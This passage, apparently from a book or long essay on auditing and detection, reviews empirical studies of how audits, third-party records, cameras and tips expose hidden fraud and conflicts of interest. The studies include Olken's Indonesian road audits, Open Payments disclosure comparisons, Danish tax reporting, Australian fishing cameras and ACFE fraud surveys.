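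Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, raised the chance of a government audit from about 4% to essentially 100% in 283 of these villages. He randomized by subdistrict because news of an audit in one village would soon reach its neighbours. The chosen villages learned before they bought any materials that they would be audited and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting. The public reading was probably a more serious threat than prosecution, which was rare for village officials.

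Each village had to account for every rupiah, so anyone who stole money had to record it as spending on something else, such as gravel that never arrived. Olken's engineers therefore dug ten square holes at random points in each road and measured the depth of the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked suppliers and buyers about prices, and workers about their wages. Olken also built four short test roads with known quantities of material to learn how much goes missing in construction without theft.

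His measure of missing spending is the logarithm of the reported cost minus the logarithm of the engineers' estimate. If a village reported spending 80 million rupiah on a road that the engineers valued at 63 million, the result would be

$$\ln 80-\ln 63\approx 0.24,$$

or about 24%, which was also the average across the trial.

In villages without the extra audits, 27.7% of the road money was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that were sure they would be audited. With culverts, retaining walls and other small works included, the figures were 29.1% and 19.9%. The difference for roads alone narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the difference for all the works meets it. Olken's other analyses mostly give similar results, although one reduces the effect on roads to 4.8 percentage points, which could be chance. He concludes that the audits cut missing spending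 by about eight percentage points, or roughly 30% of the level in villages without them.

Almost all the cheating was in the quantities. Reported prices closely matched market prices even in villages without the extra audits, presumably because anyone can find out what a load of sand costs. In the Firm X scheme the cheating is in the price, so an auditor whose experience came from the village road projects could check the purchasing agent's deliveries carefully and still miss the overcharge.

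### What the auditors missed

Nearly 20% of the money was still missing in villages where an audit was certain. Olken had raised $p$, the chance of an audit in the deterrence condition $pdS\ge g$, to its maximum of 1. Any remaining weakness had to be in the detection rate $d$ or the sanction $S$, and he found signs of weakness in both.

The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but mostly procedural ones. Half the villages hadn't kept the daily expenditure ledger properly, 38% hadn't followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and 17% didn't have enough receipts. A missing receipt for 300 sacks of cement is suspicious, but it doesn't prove theft.

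The auditors checked the projects seriously. Villages that scored one standard deviation higher on the auditors' administrative checklist had 5.5 percentage points less money missing, according to Olken's engineers. The auditors' score for the physical state of the road had no clear relationship with missing money. In this trial, untidy paperwork was a better sign of theft than a visibly poor road, though a careful thief could presumably keep tidy paperwork.

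Audits reduced missing spending most where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose from a bad report. Olken estimates that it fell to about 6% in those villages.

The audits also seem to have encouraged favouritism towards relatives in hiring. The auditors inspected the accounts and the construction site but didn't check whether the people working on the road were related to the people running it. In Olken's household survey, relatives of village officials were about eight percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in the others. For relatives of the project head, the difference was about 14 points. These differences are large, because only about 30% of households had anyone in paid work on the road.

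The hiring of relatives may have an innocent explanation. A project head worried about an audit might hire his brother because he trusts him to work hard. Olken tested this by looking at villagers with many social connections, whom an official might also trust, and found no significant increase in hiring among them. Relatives of officials were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. He calls the evidence for nepotism suggestive but not definitive.

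If the relatives were getting favours, the payroll would still be accurate. An entry recording six days' wages for a labourer who worked six days passes every test of the accounts, even if he is the project head's brother. The payroll doesn't record that relationship, just as the purchasing agent's log doesn't record that her husband owns Firm X. Olken could measure the pattern only because he had surveyed the households.

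### Could the villagers do the checking?

Olken ran another experiment in the same villages to see whether ordinary people could monitor the project instead. He sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials explained how they had spent the money, and in some villages he added an anonymous comment form. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%. Neither measure had a clear effect on total missing spending, and the estimated reductions were only about 1.5 to 3 percentage points.

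The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the analysis, but had no effect on missing materials, which made up a much larger part of the budget. Olken suspects that labourers came to the meetings to defend their own pay, whereas no one person lost much when some of the gravel disappeared. Similarly, some of Langbein's trust beneficiaries have too little at stake to sue. A principal's right to question the accounts works best when someone expects to recover money by using it.

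### Checks on a published timetable

Both trials used audits or backchecks that the people under examination knew were possible. What happens when they also know the date?

Many air pollution monitors in the United States measure particles on only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the calendar in advance. Operating a site this way cost about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for daily measurements, according to the agency's 1993 figures. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine particle pollution on the other five days.

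Particle pollution around these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been good. So people seem to have cut pollution on monitored days mainly when a bad reading could have put the county over the limit.

Because Zou's study is not a randomised trial, it relies on the fact that very little else follows a six-day cycle. A gap caused by commuting, for instance, would follow the seven-day week. There was also no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared where a monitor on the six-day schedule was retired.

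Local governments may have helped coordinate the cuts. They can issue public warnings asking people to pollute less, and Zou found that warnings in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely on monitoring days. The weather may have justified each warning, and the bias appears only in the timing of many warnings.

Even a modest gap between monitored and unmonitored days can make a county that exceeds a pollution limit appear to meet it. Suppose the limit is 100 and a county's pollution is 104 on unmonitored days and 7% lower, about 97, on monitored days. Its true average is about 103, but the monitor's average is about 97, even though every reading is correct.

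The purchasing agent could do the same. A random sample from the whole year had about a 0.66 chance of including one of her Firm X invoices. If she knew that the auditor always sampled November, she could buy from another firm that month and reduce the chance to zero.

Yet an announced audit did reduce theft in Indonesia. One likely reason is that an engineer can dig into a road months later and still find too little gravel. Air can't be sampled after the fact, and even under Gujarat's reformed system, plants knew the dates of the auditors' visits in advance and might have turned on their pollution controls just for the day. For a company, announcing an audit is therefore less risky for bank transfers, which the bank will still have on file, than for emails, which the purchasing agent can delete beforehand.

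State and local governments also operate monitors themselves, so they can choose not to measure. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, developed a statistical test for monitors that shut down suspiciously often on high-pollution days. A monitor in Jersey City recorded 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. Equipment also breaks down by accident, so one missing day is weak evidence of a deliberate shutdown, just as Dye's managers may have stayed silent because they had no forecast to disclose. A pattern across many missing days is stronger evidence, although it doesn't prove intent.

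Continuous measurement avoids the problem of audited parties knowing the inspection date in advance. *Informed Enforcement* found that after China introduced real-time pollution monitors, local officials took more action against polluting firms and targeted it better, and total pollution fell. But the readings still depend on whoever maintains the station, as the deals between Chinese cities and their monitoring firms suggest.

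### Why these effects are not detection rates

Olken's audits reduced missing spending by about 30%. His engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits, when auditors had not yet visited most of these villages, so officials must have stolen less because they expected an audit. The 30% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of thieves the auditors caught. Auditors who would have found nothing could have had the same effect, as long as officials didn't know the audits would fail.

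To calculate a detection rate, Olken would have needed to know which villages had stolen money and what share of those the auditors identified. The auditors' findings are a poor substitute. They found problems in 90% of villages, and most of these problems were procedural, so the findings do little to show which villages had stolen money.

The Gujarat figures come closer. Under the old rules, 44.3% of readings were really over the limit and auditors reported 15.5% as over. Even if every one of those reports was correct, the auditors disclosed at most 35% of the violations. Under the new rules, the same calculation gives at most 86%. (The backchecks took place some days after the audits, so pollution could have changed in between.)

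The improvement is impressive, but it concerns something an engineer can measure with the right equipment. The old auditors failed because they had reasons not to take the sample or not to report the result. The reform gave them the money to do the work and a reason to report honestly. At Firm X, an honest and well-paid auditor can still miss the conflict if she checks only the invoices.

In Gujarat, the auditors themselves had a conflict of interest, and everyone knew about it because the plants paid them. In Indonesia, where the conflict was less obvious, the auditors didn't look for family ties, and the hiring of relatives rose while the amount of missing money fell. A company whose overcharges fall after it introduces audits therefore can't assume that its buyers have fewer hidden interests.

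To measure detection directly, a company could secretly arrange for 20 of 100 purchases to involve a supplier with an undisclosed tie to the buyer, then give its auditors the files for all 100. It could count how many of the 20 conflicts the auditors found and how many of the other 80 purchases they wrongly flagged. Neither the Gujarat nor the Indonesian researchers had a list of known conflicts to score the auditors against.

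## Studies that compare actors' own records with independent records

Hidden conflicts of interest are hard to count because usually nobody has a list of them. American medicine is a partial exception because, since August 2013, drug and medical device makers have had to report what they pay doctors. Doctors who publish research or speak at conferences normally declare their financial interests, so researchers can compare each doctor's declarations with the companies' reports and count the payments the doctor left out.

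### Doctors' declarations and company payments

The US government publishes the companies' reports in a searchable database called Open Payments. According to *Industry payments to physician journal editors*, a company that fails to report payments to licensed physicians or teaching hospitals risks a large fine. The database covers payments over $10, and *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest* reports that it had more than 15 million entries by June 2025.

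*Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* compared declarations by people who presented work at the 2023 and 2024 meetings of an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons with the payments that companies reported making to them. Of the 683 authors in the study, 165 had received enough company money to meet the study's definition of a significant potential conflict. Of these 165, 82 had declared nothing, and 37 had declared something but left out at least one company that paid them. The other 46 (28%) had declared every company that reported paying them.

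Of the 165 authors who had significant payments, only half declared anything. The paper also gives a higher figure, that 88% of authors disclosed appropriately. This figure is calculated correctly, but most of those authors had no significant payments to disclose, and a detection rate has to exclude them.

*Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting* reports payment amounts for the 2023 meeting alone, so it overlaps with these data. The median payment among the 73 authors with significant conflicts was about $30,400. Nineteen of them received more than $100,000, and the highest-paid received over $868,000. Undeclared conflicts also involved large payments. Authors who didn't declare a conflict averaged $93,056 and those who did averaged $116,447, a difference that could be due to chance.

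In the 2023 figures, about 25% of the 296 authors had a significant conflict, compared with 15% of the 249 who declared nothing. A "nothing to disclose" slide should therefore make the audience only a little less suspicious.

Disclosure was worse among American doctors who wrote studies of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* found that 149 of 247 such doctors had received more than $100 over three years. Only 28 of the 149 declared a conflict, while 101 stated that they had none and 20 made no declaration either way. Of the 121 who did not declare a conflict, 54 had received relatively small sums, between $100 and $1,000, but the other 67 had received more.

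*Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* found much better disclosure in research on drugs for inflammatory bowel disease. It covered 283 authors, 116 of whom had received relevant payments. Of these, 89 disclosed all their payments, 12 disclosed some and 15 disclosed none.

| Group | People with payments | Declared no conflict or made no declaration |
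|---|---|---|
| Surgeons' meetings, 2023 and 2024 | 165 | 82 (50%) |
| Pelvic mesh research | 149 | 121 (81%) |
| Bowel disease research | 116 | 15 (13%) |

### Why the two records disagree

The rates in the table differ partly because the studies count different things. The mesh study counts payments from $100 up, the surgeons' study counts only larger conflicts, and the bowel disease study counts only relevant payments. The studies also cover different doctors, so it is hard to separate the effect of counting rules from differences in the doctors' behaviour.

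A mismatch can arise even when a doctor hid nothing. A journal may ask only about companies connected with the article, or only about the last few years. Under a rule limited to related companies, a surgeon who speaks about hernia repair might not have to declare a payment from a maker of knee implants, but Open Payments would still list it.

The categories in the two records also differ. *Contemporary Analysis of Inconsistencies Between Physician-reported Disclosures at the AAOS Annual Meeting* compared orthopaedic surgeons' declarations with Open Payments. Six of the meeting's disclosure categories, including royalties, consulting fees and stock, had a counterpart in the database. Paid employment by a company or supplier is a serious conflict of interest, but it was among the categories without a counterpart, so researchers couldn't check those declarations against the database.

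Some discrepancies may also be errors. A doctor may forget a lunch, or a company may enter a payment under the wrong doctor's name. But few people forget a $30,000 payment, so forgetfulness is a poor explanation for most of the surgeons in the 2023 study.

Deliberate concealment is also a bit puzzling, because the company publishes the payment anyway. A surgeon who hides it must expect that nobody in the audience will look it up, and may well be right. Others may have reused an old slide or thought the money had nothing to do with their talk. Comparing two lists can't distinguish between these explanations. Checking what the same doctor declared elsewhere would help, because someone who named a company in a journal article in March and omitted it from a slide in April probably wasn't trying to keep it secret.

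The companies' payment records used to check doctors' disclosures in these studies are also a kind of self-report. The companies write the entries under threat of fines, and the doctor can't edit them, but the paying company isn't neutral. Suppose a device maker pays a surgeon to favour its implants and reports the money as a consulting fee. The label is false, but a reader of the database can still see that the surgeon has a financial tie to the company. An auditor couldn't learn that much from the purchasing agent's ledger. If neither the company nor the surgeon records the payment, the researchers would count the surgeon as honest.

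Open Payments also leaves a lot out. The mesh study dropped 52 of its 299 authors because they weren't physicians or weren't American, and the surgeons' study excluded 57% of its 1,588 authors. Five doctors in the mesh study declared conflicts for which the database had no payments. The orthopaedic study even used the surgeons' declarations as the benchmark for Open Payments.

Outside the United States, the independent record is often weaker. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest* reports that national drug-industry associations maintain most such databases and that many let doctors opt out. In the UK, companies name the recipient for only an estimated 55% of payments.

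The undisclosed shares could therefore be too high, because some omissions were legitimate, or too low, because some payments appear in neither record. Either way, the declarations alone wouldn't have revealed the problem, because a surgeon who received $300,000 can show the same disclosure slide as one who received nothing.

Many doctors didn't declare payments that anyone could look up in Open Payments. Publishing the payments may not change how doctors treat their patients either. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest* describes an analysis of earlier databases in individual US states, which found very little switching from brand-name drugs to cheaper generics. The evidence on whether publication affects the payments themselves is mixed.

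### Danish income with and without a second reporter

An outside record seems to work much better when the person receiving the self-report checks the report against it. Tax authorities routinely compare a worker's tax return with the wages an employer reports and the interest a bank reports. For other income, such as cash from weekend jobs, the return may be the only record the authority gets.

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) compared income that only the taxpayer reports with income that third parties, such as employers, also report. Their experiment used a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the rest.

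The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income.

Suppose a carpenter earns 400,000 kroner in wages and another 50,000 in cash from weekend jobs. If he leaves out some of his wages, he is almost sure to be caught, because a computer can find the error by comparing two numbers. If he leaves out the cash, the tax authority has to pick him for an audit and then find evidence of the jobs. He might therefore report all his wages and none of the cash, and an official would learn very little about his cash income from the accuracy of his wage figure.

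People with self-reported income may differ from people whose income is reported by third parties. Someone who wants to hide money has a reason to work for himself, and honest people may be more common in salaried jobs. The experiment partly addressed this problem in its second year, when researchers sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers from both groups. The letters and the earlier audits increased self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties reported.

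The theory that people report accurately when they expect someone to check explains that pattern better than honesty alone, because honest taxpayers would already have reported everything. Kleven and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by adding the difference between the two kinds of income to the standard economic model of tax evasion. They also found that higher tax rates increased evasion on self-reported income, but the effect was small compared with legal tax avoidance.

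This comparison treats the audit as the truth, but an audit can miss income. Cash that the carpenter spent at once may have left no trace. If the auditors missed more of this income than of wages, the real gap between the two kinds of income is bigger than the one they found. They could also miss wages that an employer and a worker agreed to keep off the books, if the money left no other trace. The near-zero rate is therefore strongest as evidence about employers who report honestly.

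Officials could not have found the missing income from the tax return alone. A carpenter who hides his weekend jobs files a return that looks the same as one from a carpenter who doesn't work weekends. An experienced official might notice that the first carpenter spends more than he reports earning, but only by using information from outside the return.

The village officials in Olken's study likewise cheated on quantities rather than prices, which anyone could check. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat the purchasing agent's accurate payment entries as a sign that she would be honest about who owns Firm X.

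### Cameras on fishing boats

Australian fishing crews have to record in logbooks the fish they keep, the fish they throw back, and any contact with protected animals such as seabirds, turtles and dolphins. Recording all this honestly can hurt a crew's interests. A study found that gillnet crews off South Australia had been under-reporting encounters with seals and sea lions. The fisheries regulator then closed some waters around sea lion colonies and increased monitoring. After that, the crews logged 27 encounters with dolphins in one year, compared with 13 in the previous four years combined.

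*Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers* (Emery, Noriega and colleagues, 2019) describes this history and cites several cases where observers on board kept a second record. In an Australian sardine fishery, crews reported only 3.6% of the dolphins that observers recorded inside the nets, and 1.9% of the deaths. Some errors have causes other than concealment. Crews in Hawaii left out blue sharks because they were too busy, and logged too many blue marlin because they mistook other fish for them.

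On 1 July 2015, the Australian regulator introduced cameras and sensors on boats in several fisheries. The equipment records automatically, and crews can't add to or change what it stores. Analysts on shore review about 10% of each boat's hauls, compare them with the logbook and send the crew feedback.

This is a small sample, but repeated omissions are risky. If the analysts choose hauls at random, a crew that leaves out a seabird from one haul has a 10% chance of having that haul reviewed. If it does this in 20 hauls, the chance that the analysts review at least one of them is

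$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88.$$

Emery and colleagues compared the first two years of camera monitoring with the six years before it. They used only boats that had fished in every year, 28 in the eastern tuna and billfish fishery and 16 in a gillnet fishery that catches mainly gummy shark. The table gives their estimates of what the tuna crews logged per 1,000 hooks.

| Logged per 1,000 hooks | Before cameras | With cameras |
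|---|---|---|
| Target fish kept | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| Target fish thrown back | 0.70 | 1.37 |
| Other fish that crews usually keep, thrown back | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Fish that crews usually discard, thrown back | 3.11 | 6.88 |
| Turtle encounters | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Seabird encounters | 0.0006 | 0.0054 |

After the cameras were introduced, the discards that crews logged roughly doubled, logged turtle encounters rose sixfold and logged seabird encounters rose ninefold. The seabird rate went from about one for every 1.7 million hooks to about one for every 185,000. The number of target fish the crews kept hardly changed.

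The kept fish are a useful comparison because crews had little to gain from misreporting them even before the cameras, since the regulator independently verifies the catch when a boat lands. Nobody ashore could count the fish and birds returned to the sea, so the tuna crews' logbooks had a gap much like the one in Danish tax returns. The cameras seem to have narrowed it.

### Did the logs improve, or did the sea change?

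The regulator introduced the cameras everywhere in these fisheries at about the same time, so it had no randomly chosen group of boats without cameras for comparison. The crews might actually have caught more unwanted fish and met more birds in 2015 and 2016. Emery and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think it unlikely that so many kinds of fish became more common at once while landings stayed steady. Seabirds, turtles and marine mammals also breed too slowly for their numbers to jump in a couple of years.

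The cameras could also have changed how crews fished. Crews that know they are being filmed may take more care to avoid birds. If so, the true number of encounters would have fallen, and logging would have improved by more than the figures suggest. Crews may also throw back fish they would once have kept. The small change in kept target fish is some evidence against this, but the study didn't measure it directly.

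The gillnet fishery provides better evidence that crews changed their reporting. The regulator had told these crews that it mainly wanted better records of dolphins and sea lions. Logged encounters with dolphins rose from 0.0002 to 0.0022 per 1,000 metres of net, and those with seals and sea lions from 0.0001 to 0.0012. Six months in, managers said they would tolerate incomplete records of discarded fish. Logged discards of gummy shark still rose, but those of other fish did not rise significantly.

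Conditions at sea are unlikely to have changed in a way that matched the regulator's priorities, so a change in reporting is the more likely explanation. However, a change in paperwork also made the discard figures less certain. For the first ten months, gillnet crews had to record only the weight of discarded fish, so the researchers had to estimate the number of fish in some cases.

The logbooks were more complete when boats carried cameras, but they were not necessarily accurate. *An evaluation of the reliability of electronic monitoring and logbook data* (Emery, Noriega and Parsa, 2023) compared gillnet crews' logbooks with the camera record. The two agreed well for most kept fish but less well for discards, and some boats' logbooks matched the camera record much more closely than others'.

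The 2019 study had no such direct measure for the years before the cameras, so it inferred the earlier omissions from the jump in logbook reports. Cameras also have limits. They can't record an animal that falls off the hook under water, and an analyst may recognise an albatross on film without being able to tell its species. If an analyst counts four discarded sharks and the crew logs five, the crew's count may be the correct one.

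To find the omissions, officials needed a second record, or at least the later logbooks that crews wrote once a second record existed. An official with only the old logbooks might have noticed a boat that recorded no seabirds while its neighbours did. But if nearly every crew left birds out, the logbooks would match and none would look odd.

### The record has to be compared with the log

Cameras alone may not improve logbook reporting. Emery and colleagues cite a pilot study of tuna boats near Palau, in the Pacific, which found no significant difference in logged catches or discards between boats with and without cameras. The Palau boats could in principle have faced penalties, but nobody checked random parts of the logbooks against the film or sent crews feedback. Emery and colleagues think these checks and feedback explain at least part of the improvement in Australia.

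A single comparison between two fisheries is weak evidence, because they differ in other ways and a pilot study may be too small to detect a change. But the explanation also fits the difference between Danish taxpayers and American doctors. The Danish tax authority checks returns against third-party reports. If a conference accepts a surgeon's disclosure slide without looking him up in Open Payments, he is unlikely to be caught, even though anyone can search the database for free. The organisers could probably get more complete declarations by checking a random tenth of them and telling everyone beforehand.

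The Australian crews improved even though the regulator had no general standard for acceptable logbooks and no set penalties for bad ones. Emery and colleagues expect penalties to help further. In British Columbia, a crew whose discard records fall short may face a full review of its film, or have to take an observer to sea at its own expense. Both penalties punish the omission and make later ones easier to detect, so the regulator doesn't have to rely on a large fine.

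A company could copy the Australian system to check its purchasing log. Someone outside the purchasing agent's department would compare her log entries for a random tenth of her orders with the rivals' quotes in a separate mailbox, and tell her about any differences. She would probably start to log more unwelcome quotes.

When the regulator was looking for dolphins, the gillnet crews logged more of them but did not log more of most discarded fish. A purchasing agent might likewise become scrupulous about quotes but still answer "no" in the conflict-of-interest field, since she would have no reason to mention her husband. To check that answer, the company would need a record of what suppliers pay its staff. It could require every supplier to declare such payments, much as Open Payments does for device makers. Honest suppliers would report their gifts and lunches, but Firm X could leave out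 the £20,000.

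## How frauds by employees and fiduciaries were discovered

Among known workplace frauds, tips have exposed far more than audits have. A tip is a report of suspected misconduct from someone who is neither the actor nor an auditor. Even if the purchasing agent and Firm X both keep the £20,000 out of their records, a colleague might recognise the agent's husband at Firm X's trade fair stand and report it, or a rival supplier might complain that it never wins an order.

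The main figures come from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. It covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. Each investigator who took part described the largest such case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025. The typical fraud lasted 12 months and cost $104,000.

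### What first brought the frauds to light

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| Document examination | 5% |
| Account reconciliation | 5% |
| By accident | 4% |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% |
| External audit | 2% |
| Surveillance | 2% |
| Police | 2% |
| Confession | 1% |
| Other | 5% |

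Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%, while 14% were anonymous. The shares add up to more than 100% because some cases had more than one source. Only 2% came from competitors, so the company shouldn't rely on Firm X's rivals for tips.

Only 1% of the frauds in ACFE's data were discovered because the perpetrator confessed. ACFE didn't ask what leniency employers had offered, so this figure can't be used to test Kaplow and Shavell's model of confessions. But it suggests that an employer who relies on staff to report their own fraud will hear about very little of it.

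The figure for external audits is also low, although outside auditors examined the financial statements of 83% of the victim organisations. Even if every fraud that external auditors exposed was at one of these organisations, they were the first to expose only about 2.4% of the frauds there. The same calculation gives at most about 19% for internal audit, which 80% of victims had, and about 6% for automated monitoring, which 49% had in some form.

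A $104,000 fraud is often immaterial to the accounts that external auditors examine. The frauds that auditors did expose were larger than average, with a median loss of more than $300,000, and had typically lasted 18 months. At least half of all the frauds lasted a year or more, so many must have continued through an annual audit that didn't expose them.

### Why these shares are not detection rates

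Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's figures, and external audits uncovered 2%. These percentages are not shares of all fraud, because the figures leave out frauds that nobody found.

The figures also count each fraud only under the method that detected it first. Suppose a company has 100 frauds in a year, and its December audit would catch 40 of them. If colleagues report 30 of those 40 over the summer, the survey attributes only ten to the audit, even though the audit would have caught all 40 without the tips. Tips have an advantage because a colleague can report fraud on any working day. The survey also can't measure how many frauds an audit prevents.

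Small frauds are probably under-represented in the ACFE survey because each investigator described only their largest case. Internal auditors made up 22% of participants and external auditors only 2%, which could affect which discoveries ACFE hears about. ACFE counted only completed investigations in which the investigator was reasonably sure who committed the fraud. This excludes tips that led nowhere, so the survey provides no false-positive rate for tips.

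A tip doesn't prove anything by itself either. Suppose a colleague tells the company that the purchasing agent's husband owns Firm X. The company still has to find out whether this is true, what she bought and whether she overpaid. Once it has checked Firm X's ownership and rival prices, her log of the ten orders is the easiest way to work out the loss. If she claims that she placed only two orders with Firm X, the company can use her own entries to disprove it.

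Employers referred 54% of ACFE's cases to the police, and 72% of those referrals ended in a guilty plea, a no-contest plea or a conviction at trial. Only about four in ten cases led to a criminal conviction. The rest aren't necessarily weak, because many employers chose not to go to the police when they thought internal discipline was enough or feared bad publicity. But the evidence of guilt for most frauds in the survey is the investigator's own judgement.

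### Corruption and conflicts of interest

ACFE counts conflicts of interest as a form of corruption, along with bribery, extortion and illegal gifts. Corruption occurred in 45% of the cases and had a median loss of $150,000. It typically lasted 12 months, as did fraud in general. The survey has no separate figure for conflicts of interest, so it can't show how long they stay hidden compared with bribes.

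The purchasing agent works in the department where corruption was most common. Of the 117 cases in which the main culprit worked in purchasing, 83% involved corruption, compared with 35% in accounting. Corruption usually takes more than one person, and 62% of these cases had at least two culprits. Having accomplices makes false documents easier to produce, but it also means more people know about the scheme and might talk.

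ACFE doesn't break down detection methods by type of fraud, but its regional figures suggest that tips are especially important for detecting corruption. In the United States and Canada, 33% of cases involved corruption and tips exposed 36% of all cases. The corresponding figures were 67% and 50% in Southern Asia, 61% and 54% in Latin America, and 61% and 52% in the Asia-Pacific region. This evidence is weak because the regions differ in many other ways, including how willing people are to report a colleague.

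Colleagues may notice things that a log doesn't contain. In 39% of all cases the fraudster was living beyond their means, and in 29% of corruption cases the fraudster was unusually close to a supplier or customer. ACFE reports that 84% of fraudsters showed at least one of the 20 warning signs it asked about.

These percentages come from investigators looking back at people they already believed were guilty, and ACFE has no comparison group of honest employees. Since few employees take kickbacks, most who are friendly with a supplier could still be honest.

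### How fraudsters treated the records

Most of the fraudsters tampered with records, and only 11% of the cases involved no concealment. Investigators could name several concealment methods for the same case.

| Method of concealment | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Created false physical documents | 39% |
| Altered physical documents | 33% |
| Created false electronic documents | 28% |
| Altered electronic documents | 28% |
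| Destroyed or withheld physical documents | 19% |
| Created false transactions in the accounting system | 19% |
| Deleted or withheld electronic documents | 17% |
| Altered transactions in the accounting system | 14% |
| Deleted or left out transactions in the accounting system | 12% |

A tamper-evident log could expose records that were later altered or deleted, but not records that were false from the start. Creating false documents was at least as common as altering real ones, so a company that protected its logs only against later changes would miss much of the concealment.

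The purchasing agent's original scheme needs almost no tampering, so an investigator filling in ACFE's survey might put her among the 11%.

### Do audits and hotlines reduce losses?

ACFE also compared victim organisations that had a particular safeguard with those that didn't. At organisations that used surprise audits, the median fraud cost $74,000 and lasted 8 months, compared with $149,000 and 16 months at those that didn't. For automated or other proactive data monitoring, the figures were $70,000 and 9 months, compared with $150,000 and 16 months. External audits were associated with a smaller difference, $100,000 and 12 months compared with $150,000 and 15 months.

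Fraud losses were half as large at organisations that used surprise audits, but the audits may not be the reason. All 18 of the safeguards that ACFE studied went with lower losses, including employee support programmes such as counselling for debt and addiction. Organisations with such programmes had a median loss of $80,000, compared with $125,000 for those without. Counselling might stop a few desperate people from stealing more, but it's more likely that well-run organisations lose less and also tend to have everything on ACFE's list. Size matters as well, since 52% of larger organisations used surprise audits but only 16% of those with fewer than 100 employees did.

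The median loss among discovered frauds can also fall simply because a company discovers more small frauds. Suppose a company knows of three frauds, costing £50,000, £100,000 and £150,000. It starts surprise audits and finds four more that cost £10,000 each. Its median loss drops from £100,000 to £10,000, although the three big frauds cost the same as before. The audits do find more fraud, but the lower median doesn't show whether they would limit large frauds.

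ACFE's claim about training is weaker still. It says that employees whose organisations trained them to recognise fraud were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed one, because 71% of the employees who gave such tips had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the victim organisations trained their employees anyway. Out of every 100 organisations, then, 67 with training produced 71% of the employee tips and 33 without it produced 29%. That makes tips about 1.2 times as likely at an organisation with training. (This treats each organisation as equally likely to have a fraud that its staff could report.)

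The safeguards may still work. ACFE's comparisons are a reason to test surprise audits in a randomised trial, as Olken did with announced audits in Indonesia, but the comparisons can't replace such a trial.

### How much fraud nobody finds

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud at large American companies goes undiscovered.

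Andersen, one of the world's five biggest audit firms, had audited the energy company Enron. In October 2001 Enron acknowledged that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, was asking about possible conflicts of interest in some of its partnerships. Enron's accounts were badly misleading, and both companies collapsed. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look for problems they might later be blamed for. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched Andersen's former clients for accounting problems like Enron's.

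Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets of more than $750 million. They counted only misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Since the companies couldn't have foreseen Andersen's collapse, the extra scrutiny that followed can't have deterred them beforehand. The comparison therefore separates detection from deterrence, which Olken's trial couldn't do.

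If the two groups were equally dishonest, and the extra scrutiny exposed everything at the former Andersen clients, then

$$\text{normal detection rate}=\frac{\text{share of other companies exposed}}{\text{share of former Andersen clients exposed}}.$$

Suppose 10 of every 100 companies in each group are committing fraud, and the scrutiny exposes all ten among former Andersen clients. If only three or four of every 100 other companies are exposed, about two-thirds of the frauds among them are still hidden.

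The study used four measures of misconduct. The numbers of companies below follow from the totals and ratios that Dyck and colleagues report.

| Type of misconduct | Former Andersen clients exposed | Other companies exposed | Estimated normal detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged fraud that auditors exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
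| Alleged fraud in shareholder lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC action over accounting or auditing | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues rely most on corrected accounts and on fraud that auditors exposed, because new auditors are best placed to find accounting problems. Together these give a detection rate of 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). They estimate that in an average year about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud, which mostly means misleading investors. This fraud is alleged, because the companies settled out of court and no judge ruled on whether they intended to deceive anyone.

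### How far to trust the one-third figure

The result depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. Dyck and colleagues checked this with eight measures of actual or likely misconduct from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Andersen had more utilities and fewer banks among its clients, but leaving out some of those industries barely changed the results. From 2004 to 2006, once the extra attention had faded, the two groups no longer clearly differed, which makes it less likely that Andersen's clients were simply more dishonest.

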